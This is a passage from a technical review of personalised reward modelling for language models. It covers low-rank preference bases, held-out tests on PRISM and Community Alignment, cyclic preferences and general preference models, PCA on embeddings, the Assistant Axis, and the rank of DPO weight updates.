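| Ben's direction | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |

Column 1 represents only detail in both bases. Ana's total weight on it is 2 in the first basis and 0 in the second, while Ben's is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. Each answer scores the same in both bases, but someone who looked only at the second might conclude that Ana doesn't care about detail.

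The second basis comes from multiplying the first by the 2-by-2 matrix R with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and multiplying the weights by this inverse cancels the change:

(V R)(R⁻¹ w) = V w

The same cancellation works for any invertible R. Since the likelihood and both penalties depend only on V w̄ and V δ_u, more data would not help choose between the bases. Eldagla and colleagues note that a suitable R can give a column any desired cosine with a named concept without changing any prediction. They therefore interpret only the population direction and the users' own directions, which are the same in every basis.

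They suggest finding axes of disagreement that do not depend on the basis by putting every user's V δ_u in a table, centring it and computing its principal axes. This applies PCA to differences between people, whereas Luo and colleagues applied it to differences between answers. The resulting axes would be informative only if the deviations helped predict people's choices.

### Removing the personal terms

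The main experiment used 200 annotators from the English part of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. The typical annotator made only 67 comparisons, but the pair count is higher partly because one choice among four answers can produce three pairs. The team held out 20% of conversation turns for validation and another 20% for testing. Other turns from the same conversation could remain in the training data, which should, if anything, help the personal terms.

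The embeddings came from Skywork-Reward, the reward model that LoRe also used. Skywork-Reward's pretrained head predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, and RBD scored about three percentage points higher at every rank from 1 to 20. LoRe, run on the same data after the team had repaired its preprocessing fault, predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, about three points below the pretrained head. RBD predicted 72.5% of the training choices and 67% of the held-out ones. With one column, LoRe could memorise little and nearly matched the pretrained head.

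The team then set every δ_u to zero, which changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, averaged over ranks and random starting points. That is about six of the 9,010 test pairs. All of RBD's advantage over the pretrained head therefore came from the population direction.

Too strong a penalty on the deviations could have caused this result, so the team varied the penalty weight λ_δ from 0 to 16. The personal terms made no reliable difference at any setting. Even with λ_δ = 0, however, training stopped once the validation objective levelled off, and stopping early restrains the personal terms much as a penalty would. Restricting the test to the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250, produced no gain either.

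A small basis should be most useful for new users. Eldagla and colleagues fitted V and w̄ to 140 annotators, froze them, and learned only δ_u for each of the other 60. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Pairs from each new user | Population direction alone | With a personal deviation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 points |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 points |
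| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 points |

Adaptation never helped, but the evidence that it hurt is weak, because the loss at five pairs is no larger than its variation between runs. The population direction alone beat the pretrained head by 2.9 points on these new people, almost as much as on the people used to fit it.

The PRISM analysis used 1,029 participants with a median of 15 held-out pairs each. A participant's own direction predicted their choices no better than the direction of another participant chosen at random. The test is fairly precise, with 15,754 held-out pairs in total, but each person's direction is hard to estimate from so few choices. This result is therefore weaker evidence than the one from Community Alignment.

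### Planted preferences

A method that cannot detect individual preferences would find none in real data even if they existed. To test whether their method could detect them, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users, each of whom likes some of ten concepts and dislikes others. All 60 judged answers from the same pool of 1,200. If each user had judged answers written specially for them, one shared direction could have succeeded by detecting whom an answer was written for.

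A single shared direction predicted 52% of choices on one split of these data, while the user's own direction predicted 91%. Over four runs, a user's own direction was on average 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

This control is easier than real data because the artificial users never make mistakes and the data excludes pairs that a user would find nearly equal. The users' tastes are also simpler than ten concepts suggest. RBD predicted 89% of choices with one column, so most of the disagreement among the 60 users runs along a single direction. LoRe needed two columns for the same accuracy because its weights cannot be negative, so it can represent opposite tastes only with a column and its reverse. RBD's high accuracy does not show that it identified individual users, since in a related test it assigned roughly half of them to another user's planted direction.

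The second control used the real PRISM embeddings. The team picked a direction and split the participants into two groups. To give the groups opposite preferences, they replaced each difference vector's component along that direction with one that pointed one way for the first group and the other way for the second. RBD predicted 54% of held-out choices without an added component and about 83% with one. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal some individual preferences.

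But the added component was half as long as a typical difference vector, so it made up about a fifth of the squared length of a typical altered vector, while the average share for each of the 4,096 directions is about 0.02%. The added preference also influenced every pair, whereas a real preference for, say, religious content matters only when the answers differ in that content. The published results go from no signal to this very strong one, and then to one eight times stronger. Testing weaker signals would show how large an individual difference must be for RBD to detect it.

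### Perpendicular directions with similar scores

The population direction is nearly perpendicular to the pretrained head. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.01 on PRISM and 0.05 on Community Alignment. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so on PRISM the population direction is no more similar to the pretrained head than a random direction would be.

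The population direction nevertheless predicts better than the pretrained head, with an accuracy of 63.3% versus 59.0% on PRISM and 70.5% versus 63.6% on Community Alignment. The 70.5% comes from a separate fit on a single split, and the repeated runs give about 67%. Length does not explain the accuracy on Community Alignment, where choosing the answer with more words is right only 50.8% of the time.

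Although the two directions are nearly perpendicular, their scores for the same pairs correlate at 0.63 on PRISM and 0.75 on Community Alignment. This can happen because embeddings vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose difference vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 100 and 1. The heads (1, 5) and (1, −0.2) are perpendicular, since 1 × 1 + 5 × (−0.2) = 0. Their scores have a covariance of 100 − 1 = 99 and variances of about 125 and 100, so the correlation is 0.89. Both scores depend mostly on the first coordinate, where the answers differ most. A cosine near zero is therefore poor evidence that two heads score answers differently.

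The team found the same effect when it split 941 Community Alignment annotators into two halves and fitted a population direction to each. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92 and their accuracy differed by 0.002. Different random starting points gave nearly identical vectors once training had run long enough, so the low cosine comes from using different annotators. The data determine how the population ranks answers much more precisely than they determine the vector.

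The population direction is also specific to its data set. The direction from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, fewer than the pretrained head did.

An ordinary logistic regression trained on the same pairs did worse than the population direction, scoring 57.6% on PRISM and 64.9% on Community Alignment. This is surprising because both methods end with a single linear head. The population direction's advantage probably comes from RBD's penalties and stopping rule. Tuning the logistic regression in the same way would show whether fitting personal terms alongside the shared one improves the shared one.

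### Concept labels that change with the model

Eldagla and colleagues described what the population direction rewards by comparing it with eleven concepts, including confidence, helpfulness, formatting and safety. For each concept, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote pairs of answers that differed in that quality. The researchers used the average difference between the paired answers' embeddings as the concept's direction.

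Seven of the eleven concepts were closer to the population direction than random directions usually are, but every match was weak. Confidence was the closest, with a cosine of 0.077. By comparison, the pretrained head had a cosine of 0.49 with helpfulness.

The eleven concepts also overlap heavily. Their directions have an effective rank of 3.48. The directions for five concepts related to general quality have an effective rank of 1.54, and those for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98. The seven matches are therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent findings would be.

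The team then had two language models write examples for six concepts from identical prompts. The directions computed from each model's examples had a cosine of 0.95 for creativity, 0.93 for formatting, 0.76 for confidence and −0.25 for repetition. The negative value means that an answer that scored as more repetitive along one direction would tend to score as less repetitive along the other. Chance variation in the examples cannot explain this disagreement, because directions from two halves of the same model's examples had cosines between 0.85 and 0.99.

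The average difference between two sets of texts includes everything that distinguishes them, even qualities nobody asked for. One model might illustrate repetition with a long answer that restates each point, and another with a short answer that repeats a few words. Both would be correct examples, but the direction computed from the first model's texts would also include extra length, and the direction from the second's would include brevity. When the team read the texts for repetition, it found that both models had followed the instructions.

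Such side effects can easily be much larger than a weak match. If two directions for confidence have a cosine of 0.76, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has a length of 0.65, more than eight times the 0.077 match between confidence and the population direction. With the second model's examples, diversity no longer passed the test against random directions. Eldagla and colleagues recommend averaging each concept's direction over several models, or at least reporting which model wrote the examples.

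### Why personal terms might add nothing

The simplest explanation is that people differ little in how they judge the answers in these data sets. This fits the population direction's success on new annotators, which means that people outside the fitting data want much the same things. The agreement would reflect the answers as well as the people, because real disagreement can go undetected when the candidate answers are similar.

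Individual differences could also be weak or rare. If 5% of annotators had unusual tastes and personal terms predicted their choices four percentage points better, overall accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, about as much as it varies between RBD's runs. Xu and colleagues built their model for this situation, in which a few people depart strongly from a common score. RBD penalises the squared length of every deviation, which makes it less suitable for finding a few large ones.

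A person's taste may also depend on the request. For example, someone may prefer lists in recipes but prose in personal advice. RBD adds the same δ_u for every prompt, so it can represent such tastes only if the embedding depends on the prompt. The same is true of Luo and colleagues' fixed weights.

The embeddings may have lost the relevant information, because developers trained Skywork-Reward to produce one score for everyone. Luo and colleagues' success with humour and scientific rigour on similar reward models is evidence against a complete loss, but subtler differences in values could still be missing.

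Neither control can rule out the last two explanations. The team added the PRISM preference to the embeddings after the language model had processed the text. It also computed the artificial users' choices as weighted sums of embedding features, so those preferences were linear and fully present in the embedding by design. Repeating the analysis with embeddings from a general language model, and with personal weights that can depend on the prompt, would help separate the explanations. Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what RBD can recover from these representations and data.

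### Individual differences in other studies

People in PRISM differ measurably in how they use the rating scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) kept one shared reward model and gave each of 1,394 participants a personal slope and offset that convert its scores into ratings. The method pulls these two numbers towards the population average when a person has supplied little data. The typical error on held-out ratings fell by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale.

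Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%, because a positive slope and an offset change the size of the scores but not which of two answers scores higher. Most of the improvement came from the offsets and remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores, so much of it reflects how generous people are with marks. The slopes are more relevant to choices, because someone with a steep slope distinguishes more sharply between good and bad answers. Accuracy on pairs, the measure in Eldagla and colleagues' tests, cannot detect this difference.

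Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, looked for personal information that predicts choices. They selected 723 PRISM participants and kept only pairs on which language-model judges disagreed, which should favour personalisation. A reward model fine-tuned on everyone's data predicted 62% to 64% of choices, depending on its size. Three personalised reward models, including PAL and VPL, predicted only 54% to 58%. Adding a written description of each user to the fine-tuned model changed its accuracy by −1.2 to +0.5 points, within the margin of error.

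Personal information did help a language model that had not been trained on PRISM choices. When Ryan and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B examples of a participant's earlier choices, its accuracy rose from 54.4% to 57.8%. Some of this gain may come from learning what PRISM participants like in general, which the fine-tuned reward model had already learned. Testing the model with examples from a different participant would have helped separate the two effects. There is some evidence that the method picked up individual information. A language model judged that 56% of the generated descriptions matched what the participant had said they wanted from a chatbot, compared with 46% to 47% for descriptions of someone else.

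*What's In My Human Feedback?* found a small but reliable gain on Community Alignment from personalising one weight, the preference for prose over lists. This need not contradict the result from RBD, because choosing the feature people disagree on most and adjusting only its weight takes much less data than learning deviations across a whole basis.

The best evidence that personal data matter comes from asking participants to judge models adapted to them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years after the original study. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on pooled preferences and trained a personalised version that places ten learned vectors for the user in front of each prompt. As in LoRe, each user's vectors are a weighted mixture of components that all users share. Participants talked to both trained versions, as well as the original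 model and a model with a personal prompt, without knowing which was which.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the original and the personalised version 5.8 points above it. Pooled preferences account for about three quarters of the improvement. The gap of about 1.5 points between the two versions was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each one first was not. Both fine-tuned versions wrote longer answers than the original. After adjustment for length, the personalised version still scored significantly higher than the original on all three main measures, while the pooled version's lead shrank more.

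This is a small positive result with real people, and RBD's test on PRISM could easily have missed an effect of that size. However, no participant tried a model with another person's vectors. The two versions also had different training objectives, so individual tastes may not explain all 1.5 points.

Inconsistent judgements also limit what any personal model can achieve. Kirk and colleagues found that a participant's ratings and ranking of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. Given the participant's profile and the conversations, GPT-4o picked the favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This result is a reason for caution about the larger gains Shenfeld and colleagues reported on PRISM profiles, because GPT-4o made the choices in that study on the participants' behalf.

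## Preferences that run in a circle and cannot be reduced to one score

All the reward models described so far, shared or personal, score each answer and so order the answers to a prompt from best to worst. But preferences can also form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce a cycle, yet a table of cyclic preferences can have the same low rank as a table that scores reproduce exactly. Preferences can therefore have few dimensions even when one score per answer is not enough to describe them.

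### Two tables of rank two

Each entry in the answers-by-answers table can be the logarithm of the odds that the row's answer beats the column's answer. If A beats B with odds of 3 to 1, B beats A with odds of 1 to 3, and the two logarithms differ only in sign. Mathematicians call such a table skew-symmetric. Its diagonal is zero because an answer has even odds against itself.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the entry for answers i and j is r_i − r_j. The left half of the table below uses scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The right half is a cycle in which each answer beats the next with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time.

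| | Scores: against A | against B | against C | Cycle: against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the left half, row C is twice row B minus row A, so two rows are enough to produce the third and the rank is 2. The rank of a table built from scores this way cannot exceed 2, however many answers it compares, because every row is a combination of a list of ones and the list of scores. In the right half, row C is minus the sum of rows A and B, so the rank is again 2. The effective rank is also 2 in both cases, because the non-zero singular values of a skew-symmetric table come in equal pairs.

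But no scores fit the cycle. They would need r_A − r_B = 1, r_B − r_C = 1 and r_C − r_A = 1, but the left sides add up to 0 and the right sides to 3. For the other table, the right sides add up to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so scores do fit it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that exact Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared answers. The model fits the cycle best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair.

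Preferences that follow a single ranking can still produce a table of log-odds with high rank. Suppose four answers have a fixed order, and the better answer in any pair is preferred with log-odds of 1, however far apart the two are in the order. The ranking predicts the more likely winner of every pair, but the table has rank 4.

Preferences can also be partly cyclic even when the majority choices don't form a cycle. Adding the two halves of the table gives log-odds of 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for A over C. The majority choices follow the order A, B, C, but the log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, rather than the 0 that exact scores would require. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits such a table into a part that scores can represent and a cyclic remainder. When every pair has an entry, each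 answer's score is the average of its row, here 1, 0 and −1, and the remainder is the cycle from the right half.

### Vectors in place of scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace each answer's score with a short vector. They call this the general preference model. With two numbers per answer, the rule is

log-odds that A beats B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the two answers reverses the sign, as it should. If every answer has 1 as its second number, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. If the three answers are instead (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), they are evenly spaced around a circle, and each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or about 70% of the time. Both arrangements use two dimensions and differ only in the positions of the points.

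Longer vectors add one such product for each additional pair of numbers, so vectors with 2k entries can represent any skew-symmetric table of rank up to 2k. In practice, a language model outputs a vector of length one for each answer, and a small additional network computes a weight for each pair of numbers from the prompt. Comparing K answers takes K passes through the language model. Models that take two answers as input together can also represent cycles, but the number of passes they need grows with the square of K.

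Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that two dimensions can represent a cycle, but not a cycle together with an answer that beats all its members. In two dimensions, an answer beats only those in the half-circle on one side of it, and these can be ordered by their angle, so they cannot form a cycle. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score to the vector product. An excellent answer can then win because of its high score, while weaker answers still beat one another in a circle.

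### Accuracy as the number of dimensions rises

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic data sets from UltraFeedback, which rates each answer on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They chose sets of three answers in which A beat B on one quality, B beat C on another, and C beat A on a third. The general preference model predicted 100% of these choices, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any ranking gets at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 62.9% is close to the most a single score can achieve. The test pairs came from the same data set as the training pairs. This is evidence that the model can learn cycles, but not that anyone has cyclic preferences, because the quality that decides the winner changes from pair to pair.

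The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on two benchmarks of ordinary preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran the RewardBench tests, and Huang and colleagues ran the RewardBench 2 tests.

| Dimensions | Gemma 2B, RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, RewardBench 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Bradley–Terry) | 74.9 | 90.6 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| 2 | 80.3 | 91.4 | 55.3 | 70.1 |
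| 4 | 80.4 | 91.6 | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| 6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | not reported | not reported |
| 8 | 81.0 | 91.9 | not reported | not reported |

On RewardBench, most of Gemma's gain comes from adding a second dimension, and Llama gains little from any added dimension. On RewardBench 2, extra dimensions make no consistent difference.

Neither benchmark can show that preferences are cyclic. Each RewardBench item has only two answers, which cannot form a cycle. Most RewardBench 2 items require picking the best of four answers, which a model can do by giving each answer a single score. The higher accuracy on RewardBench probably comes from other differences between the models, such as the fixed vector length or the weights that depend on the prompt.

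The hybrid of score and vector does slightly better on RewardBench 2, with 57.6% for Gemma and 71.0% for Llama when the vector has two dimensions. But small design choices matter almost as much. With a four-dimensional vector on Llama, letting the vector's length vary raised accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3%. The vector part can also affect the overall ranking, because it is purely cyclic only if the vectors average zero. In one trained Gemma model, they averaged (0.13, −0.51).

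Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also used the general preference model to train a language model. After three rounds of training with the 8B version and an existing method, the language model beat the reference model 41.6% of the time, as judged by GPT-4-turbo, compared with 40.9% for a model trained with Bradley–Terry scores. The first model's answers were also 22% longer, and after adjustment for length it won less often than the second (39.5% against 42.6%).

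### Learning without a best answer

If every answer loses to some other answer, there is no best answer to train a model to give. A developer can instead use a target from game theory called a Nash equilibrium, a mix of answers that wins at least half the time against any other mix. For the cycle in the first table, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four answers, where three form a cycle and the fourth beats all three. The equilibrium is then to give the fourth answer every time. A cycle rules out a single best answer only if no answer beats all the others.

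Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study how quickly a learner can approach such an equilibrium. In their model, each answer has a list φ of d known features, and

P(A preferred to B) = μ(φ(A)ᵀ Θ φ(B))

where μ is a known function such as the logistic function and Θ is an unknown skew-symmetric table of rank at most 2r. The learner chooses pairs of answers and observes one choice per round. Its regret is the amount by which its mix falls short of an even contest against the strongest opponent, summed over T rounds. The contest also includes a penalty, of strength 1/η, that can keep a model close to its starting point.

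Lee, Hong and colleagues analyze two algorithms, and the rank r appears in the regret bound above for only one of them. Greedy sampling re-estimates Θ after every round and plays the equilibrium of the estimate. Its regret is at most about ηd⁴(log T)²/C. Explore-then-commit first collects varied comparisons, fits a low-rank Θ, and then keeps to one mix. Its regret is at most about √(ηrT)/C², so quadrupling r doubles the bound. Both formulas omit constants, and the second also omits logarithmic factors. The researchers also prove a bound for each algorithm that does not depend on η.

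C measures how well the exploratory answers cover the feature space. It is the average square of the features along the direction where that average is smallest, and the theorems assume that it is above zero. C reintroduces a dependence on the number of features, d, because 1/C is at least d when every feature vector has a norm of at most one. The guarantee for explore-then-commit also applies only when T exceeds about dr/C⁴, which is at least d⁵r. With r = 1, that is about 33,000 comparisons for eight features and about 10¹⁸ for an embedding with 4,096 entries. The theorems assume low rank, as Kang's theorem does, rather than establishing it.

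### How a majority vote creates a cycle

Cycles can arise even when every individual is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. Suppose three equally large groups score three answers as follows.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If people always choose the answer they score higher, groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer beats the next by two to one. Every answer has an average score of 1, so a shared reward model would predict 50% for every pair. A model with personal weights could predict every choice without a cyclic part.

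Such a cycle among consistent people requires them to differ along at least two directions, as in the table above. To see why, suppose that an odd number of people choose without error and differ along only one direction, so they can be ordered by their weight on it. For any pair of answers that divides them, those who prefer A are on one side of a cut-off and those who prefer B are on the other. The side that includes the middle person has the majority, so the majority always agrees with that person. Since one person's scores cannot form a cycle, neither can the majority's choices.

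Liu, Long and colleagues estimated how often majority cycles would arise by drawing random shares for the six possible rankings of three answers. About 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also proved that, when at least three labellers draw their rankings independently, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of answers grows. The proof covers the case where all rankings are equally likely and the Luce model, in which each answer has a positive weight within fixed bounds and people tend to rank answers with larger weights higher.

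However, the Luce result depends on the number of labellers. In the Luce model, the probability that a person ranks A above B is A's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the population's preferences have no cycles. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel's majority can differ from the population's when two answers have similar weights. For a fixed set of answers with unequal weights, these cycles become rarer as the panel grows. The theorem is therefore a reason not to treat a few people's votes as the population's preferences, but it does not show that a large population's preferences are cyclic.

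### How often real choices are cyclic

Little direct evidence exists on whether one person's choices between language-model answers form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated data set of intransitive (cyclic) human preferences exists. The usual ways of collecting feedback also hide cycles. PRISM participants gave every opening answer a number, and numbers always form a ranking. Community Alignment annotators picked one favourite from four answers, which does not show how the other three compare.

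An experiment to test for circular preferences would show the same person all three pairs from a set of three answers, and repeat each pair several times. The repeats are needed because noise alone can produce cycles. If someone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0, one choice per pair gives a cycle about 13% of the time. If the three scores are equal, it gives a cycle 25% of the time.

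Researchers have measured cycles more often in language model judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), which covers long answers to questions, cycles appeared in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. All three rates are below the 25% that random choices would produce. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements were more inconsistent when the compared models were closer in quality, a pattern noise would also produce.

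Noise may not fully explain circular preferences in language models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that language models' choices failed statistical tests for a single ordering, and proposes that a model's answers mix several consistent orderings, much as a majority vote combines the orderings of several people. These rates cannot be used as estimates for humans, but they matter for data sets labelled by language models, such as UltraFeedback.

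The best evidence on cycles in people's pooled choices comes from public votes on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where the items being ranked are whole language models instead of single answers. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied voting rules to 33,000 conversations with 20 models. The rankings mostly agreed with the site's own ratings, but the votes contained some cycles, including one among lower-ranked models. The 20 models form 190 pairs, so each pair had about 174 votes on average, which gives a standard error of almost four percentage points for each pair's win rate. A cycle among models of similar quality could therefore easily arise by chance.

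Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and found a cyclic part larger than sampling noise would explain. This is evidence that Bradley–Terry scores do not fit the votes exactly, but there may still be no three models that beat one another in a circle. The votes also came from different people with different prompts. Even if Bradley–Terry scores fitted perfectly for each person and prompt, the pooled win rates would generally not fit a single set of scores.

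Limited attention is another possible cause. Suppose careful readers would score A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, but C's main flaw is obvious next to B and hard to notice next to A. The log-odds might then be 0.1 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and only 0.1 for A over C. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the fitted scores are close to the row averages, about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C. The reward model would rank B first, although A wins both of its comparisons. Xing shows that we generally cannot separate such lapses of attention from real differences in value using choice records alone, so the data can have a cyclic part even when what people want does not.

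## A few directions inside the language model

Researchers have also run PCA on language models themselves to find out whether a few internal directions represent what people value, and whether preference training changes a model along only a few directions. A single direction can greatly affect a model's behaviour, but its existence is poor evidence about human preferences. In one experiment, training on real preferences and training on randomly swapped ones changed a model's weights in almost the same way.

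### One component for pleasantness

In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models learn a concept of human well-being from ordinary text. They used the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a collection of moral judgements. That part contains about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios, which crowdworkers ranked by how pleasant a typical American would find them. In one pair, a person eats either an apple or a laundry pod because it looks tasty.

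1. Feed each scenario to a language model and record the embedding.
2. Rescale every entry of the embeddings to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
3. Run PCA and keep the leading components.
4. Fit a logistic regression that uses these components to predict which scenario is more pleasant. With a single component, the labels only determine which end is the pleasant one and where to put the threshold.

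With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the first component alone classified 73.9% of test pairs correctly. BERT-large, an older language model, had reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on the whole training set. The team's best result with 300 components was 81.84%, so one component achieved about three quarters of that classifier's margin over chance. Freire and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Rodionov and colleagues in which GPT-4 reached 88% with prompting alone.

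The 73.9% comes from one of the better set-ups among 14 models and five prompt wordings, and results varied more between wordings when few components were used. The choice of scenarios also helped, because the crowdworkers wrote them to differ in pleasantness and others removed sets on which they substantially disagreed. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that this selection is a form of supervision. In a mixed collection of texts, the first component might well reflect topic or style instead. The labels rank every scenario on one scale, so the experiment cannot test whether well-being has more than one dimension.

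With 300 components, accuracy never fell as models within a family grew larger, but with only the first, larger models sometimes did worse, as in the DeBERTa family. Larger models may therefore represent pleasantness better without it being their main source of variance. PCA on the differences between paired scenarios was slightly more accurate on average. Luo and colleagues later applied PCA to differences between chatbot answers.

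### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied PCA to the characters a chatbot can play. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and paired each one with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded each answer's activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes while it processes text.

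A language model then classified each answer as full, partial or no role-play. The researchers averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, so a role could produce two vectors. This gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. After the researchers subtracted the mean vector, 4 to 19 principal components explained 70% of the variance, depending on the model.

However, the components of this space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations across 18,777 assistant answers from ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the answers. Averaging over hundreds of answers removes most of this variation, much as national averages in the World Values Survey remove variation between individuals. These few components therefore describe differences between average characters, and single answers vary in many more ways.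 Lu and colleagues also suspect that their list of roles misses some dimensions.

The first component runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like evaluator, reviewer and consultant. It is very similar in all three models. The model's usual assistant character lies 3% of the range from one end of this component, but in intermediate positions on the next nine. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the usual assistant's average activation minus the average for fully played roles. In the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component is above 0.71 in every model.

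To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers steered the models, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to claim to be a human or some other being. Steering further away made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that asked the model to play a harmful character. Without steering, those prompts produced harmful answers between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time.

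A gentler method, activation capping, raises the model's position on the axis only when that position falls below a threshold. In Qwen and Llama, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests. Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the threshold and the layers, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

One direction can thus affect something that many users care about. But the PCA used no data on human choices, and when a user compares two ordinary chatbot answers, both are usually near the assistant end. Differences in their accuracy or concision may depend mainly on variation outside the space of characters. Preference training also did not create most of this space, since the components were nearly identical when Lu and colleagues fed the same answers to the version of Gemma from before assistant training.

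### Direct preference optimisation

Many studies of what preference training changes use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO needs no separate reward model, because it treats the following quantity as the score of an answer y to a prompt x:

r(x, y) = β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it, and β is a constant. The reference is usually the model before DPO. Training inserts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices more probable. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the chosen answer leads by 0.1 × log 4, or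 about 0.14 points, and the formula gives it a 53% probability of being preferred.

Nothing in this formula forces the changes to share a direction. When a model has to choose between two possible next words, the logarithm of their odds is

h · (e₊ − e₋)

where h is the activation vector in the final layer, and e₊ and e₋ are the output vectors of the preferred and the rejected word. The quickest way to favour the preferred word is to move h along e₊ − e₋. As *MetaSteer* (2026) points out, this direction varies with the pair of words, so the identity alone does not imply a common direction for all examples. Whether DPO produces one is an empirical question.

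### The rank of weight changes

A language model stores what it has learned in large matrices of weights. Researchers subtract a matrix's values before training from its values afterwards and decompose the difference, called the weight update, into directions, each with a singular value. The number of directions needed to describe the update depends heavily on the measure used.

Weak directions have considerable influence on the effective rank. The stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, depends mostly on the strongest directions. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1. Its effective rank is about 89, while its stable rank is (100 + 100) / 100 = 2. Both numbers correctly describe an update with one strong direction and many weak ones.

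Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found this pattern in real updates. The DPO experiment trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. In a control, Altaf swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left the texts unchanged but removed any overall preference. The table gives averages over the model's matrices. The first three columns are percentages of the largest possible rank.

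| Matrix | Effective rank | Directions needed for 90% of the squared singular values | Stable rank | Share of the strongest direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO update, real preferences | 81.0% | 53.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| DPO update, half of the pairs swapped | 81.1% | 53.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Update from text with scrambled word order | 74.5% | 44.0% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| Weights before any of this training | 84.6% | 59.0% | 17.8% | 2.2% |
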